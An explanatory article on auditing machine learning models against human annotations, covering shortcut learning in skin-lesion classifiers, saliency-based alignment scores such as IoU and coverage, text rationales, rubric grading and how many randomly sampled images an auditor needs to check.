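# Human annotations for auditing machine learning models: how many are needed, what they cost and when they are worth it

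## What does it mean to check a model against human annotations?

A human annotation is a mark or judgment that a person attaches to a piece of data, such as a diagnosis beside a photograph, an outline around a tumour or a grade for a paragraph. Developers train models on annotations, and later they or outside auditors use more annotations to check whether a model works. The audit compares something the model produced with the annotations people made for the same examples. Researchers call these annotations "ground truth", although the people who made them can be mistaken and can disagree with one another.

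Most audits check whether the model's answers are right. Some also check whether the model based its answers on evidence that a person would accept, and the annotations for those audits are harder to get. Software that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant (cancerous) and benign (harmless) shows why an auditor might collect them anyway.

### A skin-lesion classifier with a bad reason

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that many research groups use to train classifiers. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 21,804 images from the archive, 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign. An oval coloured patch, a chart for calibrating colour, was visible near the lesion in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The patch has no bearing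 on whether the skin beside it is cancerous, but every one of these images with a patch is benign, and nothing in the training procedure stops a model from using the patch to classify them. A feature that predicts the answer in the data without being a sound reason for it is called a shortcut.

Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network on four fifths of the images and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified 90.2% of the malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and 75.0% of the benign ones (its specificity). Then they pasted coloured patches into 361 malignant test images, taking care not to cover the lesions. On these images, sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, meaning the network now classified most of the cancers as benign.

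The shortcut may not account for all of that drop. The team also trained a second classifier on images from which they had digitally painted out the patches, so it could not learn the connection. Pasted patches lowered its sensitivity too, from 83.9% to 51.2%, possibly because it had never seen such an object. But the first classifier lost about twice as much, even though it had seen thousands of patches in training.

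Almost none of this showed in the ordinary test scores. On the full test set, the second classifier had a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 77.5%, against 90.2% and 75.0% for the first, so the two looked about equally good. The test images came from the same archive as the training images, so the patches appeared with benign lesions there too, and a classifier that relied on them still classified those lesions correctly. Leaving the patched images out of the test does not help much. Specificity then drops for both classifiers (to 53.7% and 58.6%), probably because the patches tend to be beside the easier lesions.

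Coloured patches are only one of the shortcuts in skin images. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) describes how rulers come to predict cancer. Clinicians are more likely to measure a lesion they find suspicious, so rulers appear more often in photographs of malignant lesions. The dark ring at the corners of a picture varies with the camera attachment, so it can reveal which clinic took the photograph. *CAMEO* also cites an experiment in which Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier on images with the lesion erased. The classifier still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

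The problem extends beyond research prototypes. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a network approved as a medical device in the European market. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without surgeons' violet skin-marking ink. With the ink, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means roughly 58 false alarms instead of 17 among the 107 benign moles in the set. Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised specificity to 97.2%.

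Even large general-purpose models can answer many image questions without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image-understanding benchmarks without the images, and the models kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. They also trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions without receiving the X-rays. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of open models on medical image questions and found 62.63% accuracy on the full input and 53.96% on the text alone. A model could therefore have earned most of these scores without using the images. The results don't prove that models ignore images they are given, but an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether a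 model did.

Nauta and colleagues could run their experiment because they already knew about the patches. They acknowledge that their method needs a bias that people can identify and cut out of the image. Testing a model on photographs from a different hospital requires less prior knowledge. But Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that this can reveal that a model fails on some group of patients without showing which part of the image is responsible. An auditor who does not yet know what to suspect needs some way to see what the model used.

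### Answers, evidence and free-form output

An auditor can compare a model with human annotators on its answer, the evidence it used, and the quality of any longer output it writes. Each comparison requires different work from the annotators, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Comparing answers requires answer labels, which are annotations that give the correct output for each example, such as "malignant". HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* summarises a large study of this type, in which Julien Anriot and colleagues compared AI models with 652 physicians on 1,117 everyday skin cases. Experienced specialists outperformed the models, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). This result is useful to someone buying a diagnostic system, but the same kind of comparison could not distinguish the two classifiers in the coloured-patch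 experiment.

To compare the evidence behind human and model answers, an auditor needs evidence annotations and a saliency method. In evidence annotations, people mark the parts of an input that justify the answer, such as the outline of a lesion or, in a text, the words and sentences that support a verdict (a "rationale"). A saliency method scores how much each part of the input influenced the model's output. For a photograph, it produces a map the size of the image, bright where the influence was strong. One widely used method, LIME, divides the image into regions, hides different combinations of them, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that estimates the influence of each region.

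In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) applied this to their own melanoma classifier. They ran LIME with 1,000 samples per image, kept the five regions that most supported the classifier's prediction, and measured how far those regions overlapped with the lesion outlines that accompany a 2016 ISIC dataset. The overlap yields alignment scores, which measure how well the model's evidence matches the evidence people marked. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the malignant and benign classes, was 82.2%, but sorting the images by alignment revealed a group of correct "benign" predictions that rested on artifacts outside the lesion. Those artifacts occurred only in the dataset's benign images. A dermatologist who explored the results with the researchers came to distrust the model.

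Unlike the patch-pasting experiment, the outlines did not require anyone to guess beforehand what the model might be relying on. Anything outside the outline that influences the model shows up as a mismatch, whether it is a patch, a ruler or a smear of ink.

An outline only records a location, though, and some shortcuts aren't confined to one. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, note that saliency maps are good at exposing shortcuts such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray but poor at exposing ones such as the overall brightness of an image. Even when a map highlights the right object, it doesn't show which visual property of the object mattered. For features like these, people can judge images instead of outlining parts of them. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits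 of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, describe an audit in which DeGrave and colleagues generated altered versions of skin images and combined them with dermatologists' judgment of the images. The five classifiers used pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but they also used the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A lesion outline would have been poorly suited to detecting the use of colour balance.

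The remaining comparison is for output with no single correct version, such as a treatment plan or a summary. People have to read and grade this output because a label can't settle whether it is good. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management*, Mijares, Bisch and colleagues (2026) tested two AI systems on 87 clinical images. They checked the systems' diagnoses against those in the image databases. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which system had written which plan, rated every treatment plan on eight five-point scales, for a total of 2,784 ratings.

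Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone for either system, but the plans were worse for patients with darker skin. The dermatology-specific system's average rating fell from 4.20 for the lightest group of patients to 3.47 for the darkest, even though the researchers had given it the correct diagnosis before it wrote the plans. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 29 images per skin-tone group and the two raters agreed only moderately, but both gave lower scores for darker skin. An audit of diagnoses alone would have missed this gap.

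### From a few instances to entire datasets

Answer labels often exist before anyone plans an audit. When a surgeon removes a suspicious mole, a pathologist examines it, and the diagnosis goes into the patient's record because treatment depends on it. Ordinary care doesn't require anyone to outline the pixels in a photograph that made the mole look suspicious, so a hospital may have thousands of photographs with diagnoses but no evidence annotations.

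Boggust and colleagues list the need for human annotations among the limitations of their method. They write that research datasets may come with evidence annotations, but real-world data rarely does, because collecting them takes time and effort. Even ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs of everyday objects, has boxes around the objects in only a subset of its images, so they had to restrict their analysis to that subset.

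They still thought the annotations were worth collecting. In one sentence on how many to collect, they said the number may range from "a few instances" for general research analysis to "entire datasets" when someone is deciding whether to deploy a model on a critical task.

The size of an annotation effort depends mainly on N, the number of examples that people annotate, and K, the number of people who annotate each one. For the archive images in the coloured-patch experiment, annotating a few instances might take ten outlines (N = 10, K = 1), while annotating the entire dataset with three dermatologists per image would take 65,412. Real projects fall between these extremes. Attia and Mukherjee, for instance, checked regions that they had derived from saliency maps against 2,332 outlines by dermatologists. Boggust and colleagues offered no rule for choosing a point in the range, and knowing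 that a task is critical is not enough to choose one.

Someone auditing a skin-lesion classifier would therefore still have several decisions to make. The first is whether dermatologists should outline the whole lesion or only the features that would make them suspect cancer. The auditor must also decide how many images to annotate. A shortcut that appears in nearly half of the benign images will turn up in almost any handful of them, but the auditor would need to work out how many images it takes to find one that appears in one image in five hundred, or to estimate how often the classifier depends on it. If two dermatologists draw different outlines, the auditor must judge whether a third opinion on the same image is worth more than a first opinion on a new one. The cost depends on these choices and on whether a model may draft outlines for people to correct, or replace some of the people.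 A medical regulator may also have requirements. Even careful outlines won't make the audit reliable if the saliency map doesn't accurately show what the classifier used.

An auditor who already suspects a specific problem may be able to test for it more cheaply without collecting new annotations. Nauta and colleagues, for example, measured the effect of the coloured patches without asking a dermatologist for any new outlines.

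## What must people annotate before an alignment score can be computed?

An alignment score compares two sets. For a photograph, G is the set of pixels that people marked as evidence, and S is the set of pixels that a saliency method picked out as important to the model. For text, both sets contain words. Boggust and colleagues compute three scores from G and S, which they call Shared Interest scores. Each runs from 0 to 1:

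- IoU (intersection over union) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the pixels in both sets divided by the pixels in at least one of them
- Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the human evidence that the model used
- Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the model's evidence that people had marked

Suppose a dermatologist outlines a lesion of 100 pixels and the saliency method selects 80 pixels, 40 of them inside the outline. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 pixels, so IoU is 40/140, or 0.29. Ground truth coverage is 40/100, or 0.40, and saliency coverage is 40/80, or 0.50. Half of the selected pixels lie outside the lesion, and an auditor would want to check what they show.

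IoU can be computed from the two coverages, so it adds no information to them. Whenever the sets overlap, 1/IoU = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1. IoU is convenient for sorting images, but an IoU of 0.29 could come from a model that used 29% of the lesion and nothing else, or from one that used the whole lesion and a lot of skin around it. The second model would worry an auditor much more, so the coverages are worth reporting separately.

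### Boxes and outlines

Drawing a box is quicker than tracing an outline, and many datasets have only boxes. Suppose the annotator in the example draws a loose box of 150 pixels that covers the lesion and 50 pixels of the skin beside it. Twenty of the model's salient pixels fall on that skin, so the overlap rises from 40 to 60 pixels.

| | Outline | Loose box |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels people marked (G) | 100 | 150 |
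| Pixels salient to the model (S) | 80 | 80 |
| Overlap | 40 | 60 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Ground truth coverage | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Saliency coverage | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The model and the photograph are the same, but now only a quarter of the model's evidence seems to be off target. If those 20 pixels are the end of a ruler, the box has turned a shortcut into legitimate evidence. (Ground truth coverage stays at 0.40 only because the overlap and the marked area happened to grow by the same proportion.)

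A tighter box would only partly help. An oval fills about 79% of the smallest box around it, so roughly a fifth of even a careful box around an oval lesion is background. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) acknowledges that boxes may contain irrelevant areas, especially around objects that are not rectangular. *Score-CAM* (2019), which also relies on boxes, says that outlines should be more accurate. Large objects are also a problem, because almost any saliency map will land inside a box that fills most of the picture. *Restricting the Flow* therefore uses only the 11,849 ImageNet validation images whose boxes cover less than a third of the area.

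Boxes can also favour blurry saliency maps. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, compared their saliency method with Grad-CAM, an older, widely used one, on everyday photographs with boxes. The brightest point of their map fell inside the box in 94.7% of images, against 89.0% for Grad-CAM, but their average IoU was lower, at 26.1% against 37.8%. They attribute the lower IoU to the size of the objects, because a diffuse map covers more of a large box than a focused map does. On brain scans with pixel-level tumour outlines, their method beat Grad-CAM on both measures. The tumours were also much smaller than the everyday objects, so the use of outlines may not fully explain the better result.

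For the skin-lesion audit, I would be hard to convince that boxes are enough.

Rulers and surgical ink sit right beside the lesion, so a loose box around the lesion would include them. A box would be enough if the suspected shortcut is always far away, such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray.

Beyond some point, a more precise outline is not worth paying for, because many saliency maps are coarse. The deepest layer that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used for the brain scans gives an 8 × 8 grid, or 64 cells. A tumour covering 2% of the scan occupies little more than one cell, so the map has roughly one value for the entire tumour, and a pixel-accurate border adds little. They argue from geometry that a target needs to span about four cells (6% of the image on this grid) before the map's brightest point can reliably land inside it.

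Existing annotations usually mark the object that the label names, but Boggust and colleagues point out that people may rely on a different part of the image to recognise it. Someone can recognise a dog from its face alone, but may need to see the ice rink to know that a round black object is a hockey puck. The dermatologist in their melanoma study was intrigued rather than alarmed when the classifier used skin around a lesion, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the pigmented border. If annotators outline only the pigment, that skin counts as a mismatch. An auditor interested in evidence therefore has to ask annotators to mark the evidence, and has to specify whether it includes the surrounding skin.

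### Turning a saliency map into a set

Most saliency methods give every pixel or word a score, so someone has to decide which pixels or words score high enough to belong to S. For a method that scores each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the output, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the average. For text, they added words in order of importance, starting with the most important, until the model made its original prediction from those words alone with 85% confidence.

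The cutoff affects the scores as much as the annotation does. Suppose a stricter rule shrinks S in the lesion example from 80 pixels to 40, of which 30 are inside the outline. Saliency coverage rises from 0.50 to 0.75, as it did with the loose box, while ground truth coverage falls to 0.30 and IoU to 0.27. A rule that always keeps the same number of pixels can also limit ground truth coverage. If it keeps 50 pixels and the lesion covers 500, ground truth coverage can't exceed 0.10, even if all 50 are inside the lesion. Boggust and colleagues consider such rules acceptable when the marked regions are all of similar size, as in normalised medical images.

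They also warn against comparing scores across saliency methods or cutoff rules. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied ten saliency methods and variants to one brain-scan classifier and compared all the maps with the same tumour outlines. Average IoU ranged from 4.2% to 15.4%, so an auditor can't adopt a pass mark from another study. A low IoU also doesn't prove that a model is bad, since this classifier was 97.9% accurate.

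Some scores don't need a cutoff. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the pointing game, in which the auditor takes the most important point on the map and counts a hit if it falls inside the box. Another score is the share of the image's total saliency that lies inside the marked region. Small targets get small shares, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the share by the fraction of the image that the target occupies, and call the result lift. A tumour that covers 2% of a scan and receives 5% of the saliency has a lift of 2.5, while a uniform map would give it a lift of 1.

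The share also has a weakness, because a few pixels with extreme values can dominate the total. *Restricting the Flow* reports that a very basic saliency method scored best on one network for this reason. Its alternative is to count the pixels in the box, take the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map, and count how many of those are inside the box. G and S are then the same size, so the two coverages are always equal.

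### Eight patterns of behaviour

If each example also has an answer label, the auditor can separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Boggust and colleagues combine correctness with the three scores to define eight patterns. The examples come from their tests on everyday photographs.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | Nearly the whole marked area matters for "trailer truck" |
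| Sufficient subset | Correct | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | A tyre is enough for "tractor" |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | A helmet is enough for "snowmobile" |
| Context dependent | Correct | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | The streetcar and its tracks together give "streetcar" |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The model uses the moped but answers "motor scooter" |
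| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Dogs' faces inside a shopping cart lead to "whippet" |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A church behind a moped leads to "church" |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | A truck beside a field leads to "harvester" |

The coloured patches from the skin-lesion archive would appear under "sufficient context", where the model is right for a reason outside the lesion.

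The definitions overlap, though. IoU can never exceed either coverage, so a model that uses a tenth of the lesion and nothing else has an IoU of 0.10. This case fits both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context", although the model used no context. An auditor should check both coverages before treating a low IoU as a sign of a shortcut. "High" and "low" have no fixed values, and Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing them from the distribution of scores for the saliency method and cutoff in use.

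### Marking evidence in text

For text, the evidence annotations are rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets that include rationales and proposed standard ways to measure a model's agreement with them.

For models that select passages, DeYoung and colleagues count a selected passage as a match if its IoU with a human passage, measured in words, is above 0.5. Requiring an exact match would be too harsh, since it would reject a passage for one extra word. If a person marked ten consecutive words and the model selected seven of them plus one more, the two selections share 7 of the 11 words that either includes, so IoU is 0.64 and the passage counts. Precision is the share of the model's passages that match, recall is the share of the human passages that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. DeYoung and colleagues also calculate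 all three scores word by word.

Other models score each word without selecting any. For these, DeYoung and colleagues compute precision and recall at every possible score cutoff. The area under the resulting curve, AUPRC, is high if the marked words tend to rank above the unmarked ones. AUPRC should be read against a baseline. On film reviews, word scores from LIME reached 0.280, only slightly above the 0.259 reached by random scores.

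All of these measures depend on how thoroughly people marked the text. A rationale is sufficient if it contains enough evidence to justify the answer, and comprehensive if it contains all the evidence. Suppose a film review has 20 words of evidence and the annotator stops after marking 8, which are enough to show that the reviewer liked the film. A model that selects those 8 words has a recall of 1.0, although it found only 40% of the evidence. If it selects the other 12 instead, its precision and recall are both zero, even though those words are also good evidence.

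DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark some documents again, this time exhaustively. The marked share of the text in film reviews was 19.1% in the exhaustive set, against 7.45% in the original validation set. In reports of medical trials, it was 4.47% against 1.38%. The comparison is not exact because the sets contain different numbers of documents, but the original annotators evidently left a lot unmarked.

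Annotators may not highlight all the relevant text even when asked to. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) examined six datasets and expected comprehensive rationales in four of them, because of the instructions or the way the task was built. In one of the four, annotators had to highlight every personal attack in comments by Wikipedia editors. The paper includes a comment with two attacks, only one of which the annotator had highlighted.

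If several people mark the same text, someone must merge their marks before computing a score. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text*, gave each word a 1 or 0 for each annotator, averaged these values and used a cutoff of 0.5. For claims about climate change, they needed a third value to distinguish passages that support a claim from those that contradict it and those that are irrelevant.

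Brandl and Eberle measure agreement with Cohen's kappa instead of F1. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If a person marks half the words in a text and a model picks half at random, F1 will be about 0.5. If the person marks a tenth and the model picks a tenth at random, F1 will be about 0.1. Kappa will be about zero in both cases because the two agree only about as often as expected by chance.

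One study compared the human marks with words that language models listed as their reasons, and also tested saliency methods on the same models. These methods often gave high scores to formatting and to the special markers that open a text. No annotator would highlight these, so an auditor has to decide whether to leave them out of S before calculating any overlap.

### When there is nothing to mark

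Some answers are correct because something is absent. When a comment contains no personal attack, for example, annotators who follow their instructions will highlight nothing. Carton and colleagues found that rationales covered, on average, less than 5% of the text in non-attacking comments and 35% in attacking ones.

If G is empty, ground truth coverage is undefined because it requires dividing by zero, and IoU is zero whatever the model used. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues excluded scans without tumours from their comparison because they had no target region. That is reasonable when comparing saliency methods, but an auditor who did the same would learn nothing about why the model classifies a scan as clear.

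When dermatologists outline the whole lesion, every photograph has a region to compare. Marking only the features that make them suspect cancer is closer to their actual reasoning, but it leaves many benign lesions with no marks. The coloured patches appeared only with benign lesions, so marking only suspicious features would have excluded the images that contained the shortcut. Outlining every lesion and marking suspicious features in a separate layer avoids this problem but takes more work.

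### Judging free text

Free text such as a treatment plan needs human graders, who can use ratings, rubrics or pairwise choices.

Ratings place each output on a scale, like the five-point scales that the two dermatologists used for treatment plans. Each point on the scale needs a description, or one rater will give a 4 where another gives a 3. A rubric replaces this general impression with a list of specific requirements, such as "recommends a biopsy" and "states when the patient should return". An expert writes the list and assigns points, and graders check each item. A plan that earns 6 of 8 points scores 0.75. A rubric is easier to apply consistently than a rating scale, but graders can't give credit or penalties for anything its writer didn't anticipate.

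In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs for the same case and picks the better one. Raters don't have to agree on a scale, and the result is a win rate. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing four systems takes six choices per case, or 600 for 100 cases. A win rate also doesn't show whether either output was good enough to use.

These judgments are less reusable than outlines. A lesion outline can be used to audit every model that classifies the same photograph, but a rating or pairwise choice applies only to the outputs that were judged. When the developer updates the model, someone has to judge the new outputs. Rubrics are partly reusable because their requirements still apply, though the new outputs have to be graded.

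None of this shows what the model relied on. People can rate a written explanation if the model provides one, but Brandl and Eberle restricted their study to highlighted words, partly because methods for evaluating free-text explanations are still being developed. Human-written explanations are not a safe standard either. Brandl and Eberle cite work by Wiegreffe and colleagues in which people did not necessarily prefer human-written explanations to those from language models.

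### Annotating concepts once

So far every new example has needed a new annotation. Sometimes people can write down the relevant knowledge once and use it for the whole dataset.

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing hierarchy of concepts in which, for instance, oaks and maples are trees. For each image, the method adds up the model's class probabilities through the hierarchy, so the value for "tree" is the sum over all the species. It then uses entropy to measure how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the higher level. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one option and grows as the probability spreads out.

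Suppose a model gives 60% to oak and 20% each to maple and pine. The entropy is 1.37 bits among the species but zero one level up the hierarchy, where all three are "tree". A person would understand this uncertainty. If the model gives the same percentages to elephant, mushroom and bottle, the entropy is still 1.37 bits one level up, and the uncertainty is harder to understand. Boggust, Bang and colleagues call the drop in entropy from one level to the next "abstraction match". They also measure how often a model confuses a given pair of concepts, and how often its answers favor one part of the hierarchy over another, such as specific concepts over general ones.

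An image classifier was 67.7% accurate on a dataset with 100 classes. In nearly half of its decisions, it was confident in one class or became confident one level up in the class hierarchy, but these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Most of its mistakes were therefore not confusions between similar things. The same approach can check a dataset. Reading every record would not have been feasible, so four experts used a hierarchy of 21,116 medical codes to examine the codes that hospital staff had assigned in 3,372 patient records. They found that "unspecified" codes appeared too often.

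The savings require an existing hierarchy, which may fit the task poorly. The one for images separates sharks from whales by biological differences that are barely visible in tiny photographs. Abstraction match also depends on the model being unsure, and it would be the wrong tool for the skin-lesion audit. A classifier that is 99% certain a mole is benign because of a coloured patch leaves almost no uncertainty to analyse, and two classes are too few for a useful hierarchy.

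Reviewing the visual concepts a model has learned is more promising there. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read lists of these concepts and flagged any that seemed misleading or unrelated to the class. That takes one judgment per concept instead of one per image. The system in *S²COPE* (2026) generates the concepts itself. On 29,967 skin-lesion images, it produced "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker", although nobody had given it the names of any artifacts or marked any patches.

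The researchers did use labels for the patches afterwards, to choose which groups of concepts to filter on. The filter then identified images containing artifacts with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. Retraining on the filtered data only partly removed the shortcut. Inserting a patch still caused errors in 59.9% of the malignant images that the classifier had got right, down from 74.9%.

Software may also shorten the list of concepts people must review. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a test that needs no labels for the suspected bias. It looks for concepts that become more active when a small training step corrects a missed case and less active when the step corrects a false alarm. But automatic discovery can go wrong in the same way as the model under audit, and reviewers can't judge a concept that is missing from the list. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations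 of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes an experiment with dashboard-camera footage in which the discovered concepts were mostly about the background and left out red lights.

Once an auditor has named a shortcut, a yes-or-no label on each image is enough to track it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls this a confounder label and combines it with the answer label to form groups, such as benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. Comparing accuracy between groups doesn't require outlines or a saliency method, but it does require examples in each group, and the skin-lesion archive had no malignant images with patches.

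| Score or check | What people must annotate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IoU and the two coverages | The evidence in each example, preferably as an outline | Shortcuts inside the marked region or spread over the whole image; examples with nothing to mark |
| Eight behaviour patterns | The evidence and an answer label for each example | The same, and whether context was a legitimate reason |
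| Pointing game | A box or outline for each example | Everything except the map's most important point |
| Saliency share and lift | A box or outline for each example | Whether a few extreme pixels account for the result |
| Passage or word F1 | Comprehensive rationales | Evidence by absence; valid evidence that annotators left unmarked |
| AUPRC | Comprehensive rationales | The same, and how many words the model needed |
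| Ratings and rubrics | A judgment of each output, and for rubrics a list of requirements | What the model relied on; for rubrics, anything not on the list |
| Pairwise win rate | A choice between two outputs for each case | What the model relied on; whether either output is good enough |
| Abstraction match | One hierarchy of concepts | Where the evidence was; decisions made with near certainty |
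| Concept review | One verdict for each concept | Concepts missing from the list |
| Accuracy by group | An answer label and a yes-or-no shortcut label for each example | Shortcuts that nobody has named; groups with no examples |

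## What can a few annotated examples show?

Boggust and colleagues suggest interactive probing when an auditor annotates only a few images. It works on images that nobody has outlined, because the auditor draws the annotation during the audit. The auditor can then redraw it to ask a different question.

1. The auditor opens an image and brushes over a region, which becomes G.
2. The software computes a saliency map for every class the model knows. For an ImageNet classifier, that means 1,000 maps of one photograph. It applies a cutoff to turn each map into a set S.
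3. It calculates IoU and the two coverages between the region and each of the 1,000 sets.
4. It lists the classes with the highest scores.

Their example photograph shows an otterhound, which is a shaggy hunting dog, along with a person and a stone wall. They marked six regions in turn.

| Region marked | Top three classes by IoU |
|---|---|
| The dog's face and body | Leonberg, Great Pyrenees, malamute |
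| The dog's head | Saluki, Afghan hound, basset |
| The dog's snout | Saluki, Old English sheepdog, Sealyham terrier |
| The person's hat | Sombrero, cowboy hat, bonnet |
| The person's hand | Cleaver, space bar, notebook |
| The stone wall | Cliff, cliff dwelling, promontory |

Even the snout alone brings up dog breeds, so the classifier seems to have learned features that dogs share. But "otterhound" isn't in any of the top threes, although the classifier was trained on that class. The hand is the most useful result for an auditor. ImageNet has no class for hands, so the classifier may have learned to associate them with things people hold or touch.

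These results are leads to follow up. One of the 1,000 classes will rank first whatever the auditor marks, and a high rank for "cliff" doesn't mean that the classifier would ever give that answer. The hand lead has some support from *BlueGlass* (2025), which looked at the 64 strongest examples of each feature inside a different model, an object detector, and found a feature that responded strongly to hands.

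### Half an hour with a dermatologist

The dermatologist came to distrust the melanoma classifier in a single 30-minute session. Boggust and colleagues showed examples from each of the eight patterns and let the dermatologist decide what to look at next. The dermatologist thought well of the classifier after seeing malignant lesions on which it agreed with the outlines ("obviously it does a pretty good job"), but then saw images in which it had relied on artifacts or skin far from the lesion. The dermatologist could tolerate a few of these, but there were too many, and concluded, "I would discard the model."

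The dermatologist could audit the classifier in half an hour with a few images because other people had already outlined every lesion in the dataset that the software sorted. Boggust and colleagues think that a random selection of images might have missed the problem and wouldn't have shown how often it occurred.

They also spent 45 minutes with a machine learning researcher who had studied a model of beer reviews by skimming a long unsorted file. With the reviews sorted by alignment, the researcher quickly noticed that the word "beautiful" was enough for the model to predict a high score for appearance. The researcher also found reviews with wrong or incomplete annotations, which they had not come across in the earlier reading. Both sessions are good evidence that sorting saves an expert's time, but they don't show that an auditor can skip the annotation.

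### What twenty images can rule out

Now suppose that nothing has been sorted, and the auditor draws n images at random and examines each one. Let p be the share of all images that show a particular fault. One random image misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A random sample of 20 images has an 88% chance of showing a fault at least once if the fault is in 10% of the images, but only an 18% chance if it is in 1% of them. The coloured patches appear in 46% of benign images, so five random benign images are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one patch.

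The same formula gives a limit on what the auditor may have missed. Suppose none of the n images shows the fault. The largest p that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 20, the solution is p = 13.9%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It gives 15% for 20 images, slightly above the exact answer, and 1% for 300.

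| Random images examined | Chance of seeing a fault in 10% of images | In 1% | In 0.2% | Upper 95% limit if none shows the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 2% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 63% | 18% | 3% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% | 45% | 1% |
| 1,500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 0.2% |

An auditor needs to check about 1,500 random images to have a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut that appears in one image in five hundred. If the auditor checks only 20 and finds no shortcut, a shortcut could still appear in one image in eight.

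Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the auditor recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the auditor notices it only half the time, a fault in 10% of the images is as hard to find as one in 5%, and the chance of catching it in 20 images falls from 88% to 64%. Experts do overlook faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) inspected saliency maps for all 20 classes of an image collection by hand, but missed that their network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square.

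One example can be enough to prove that a fault exists. Another classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". That one edited image proves that the tag can decide the answer, but it can't show how often this happens. Even one failure in 20 random images is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, and narrowing that range takes a much larger sample.

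Hand-picked examples can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. If an auditor opens the ten images with the lowest alignment scores and eight of them show artifacts, the rate among those ten is 80% whether the dataset contains eight such images or eight thousand. The formulas above don't apply to hand-picked examples because they assume random sampling. An auditor who plans to report "no problems in 20 images" should choose the images at random before looking at any of them.

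### Judging clusters of images

Some methods group similar cases first, so that one human judgment covers many images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding shortcut this way, using a method they called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It starts with a saliency map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and links each map to the ones most like it. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, and a person inspects the groups.

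The horse photographs formed four groups. The classifier had used the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. A person could therefore judge four groups instead of every horse image. Rarity matters less here than in random sampling, because even an uncommon shortcut can form its own group.

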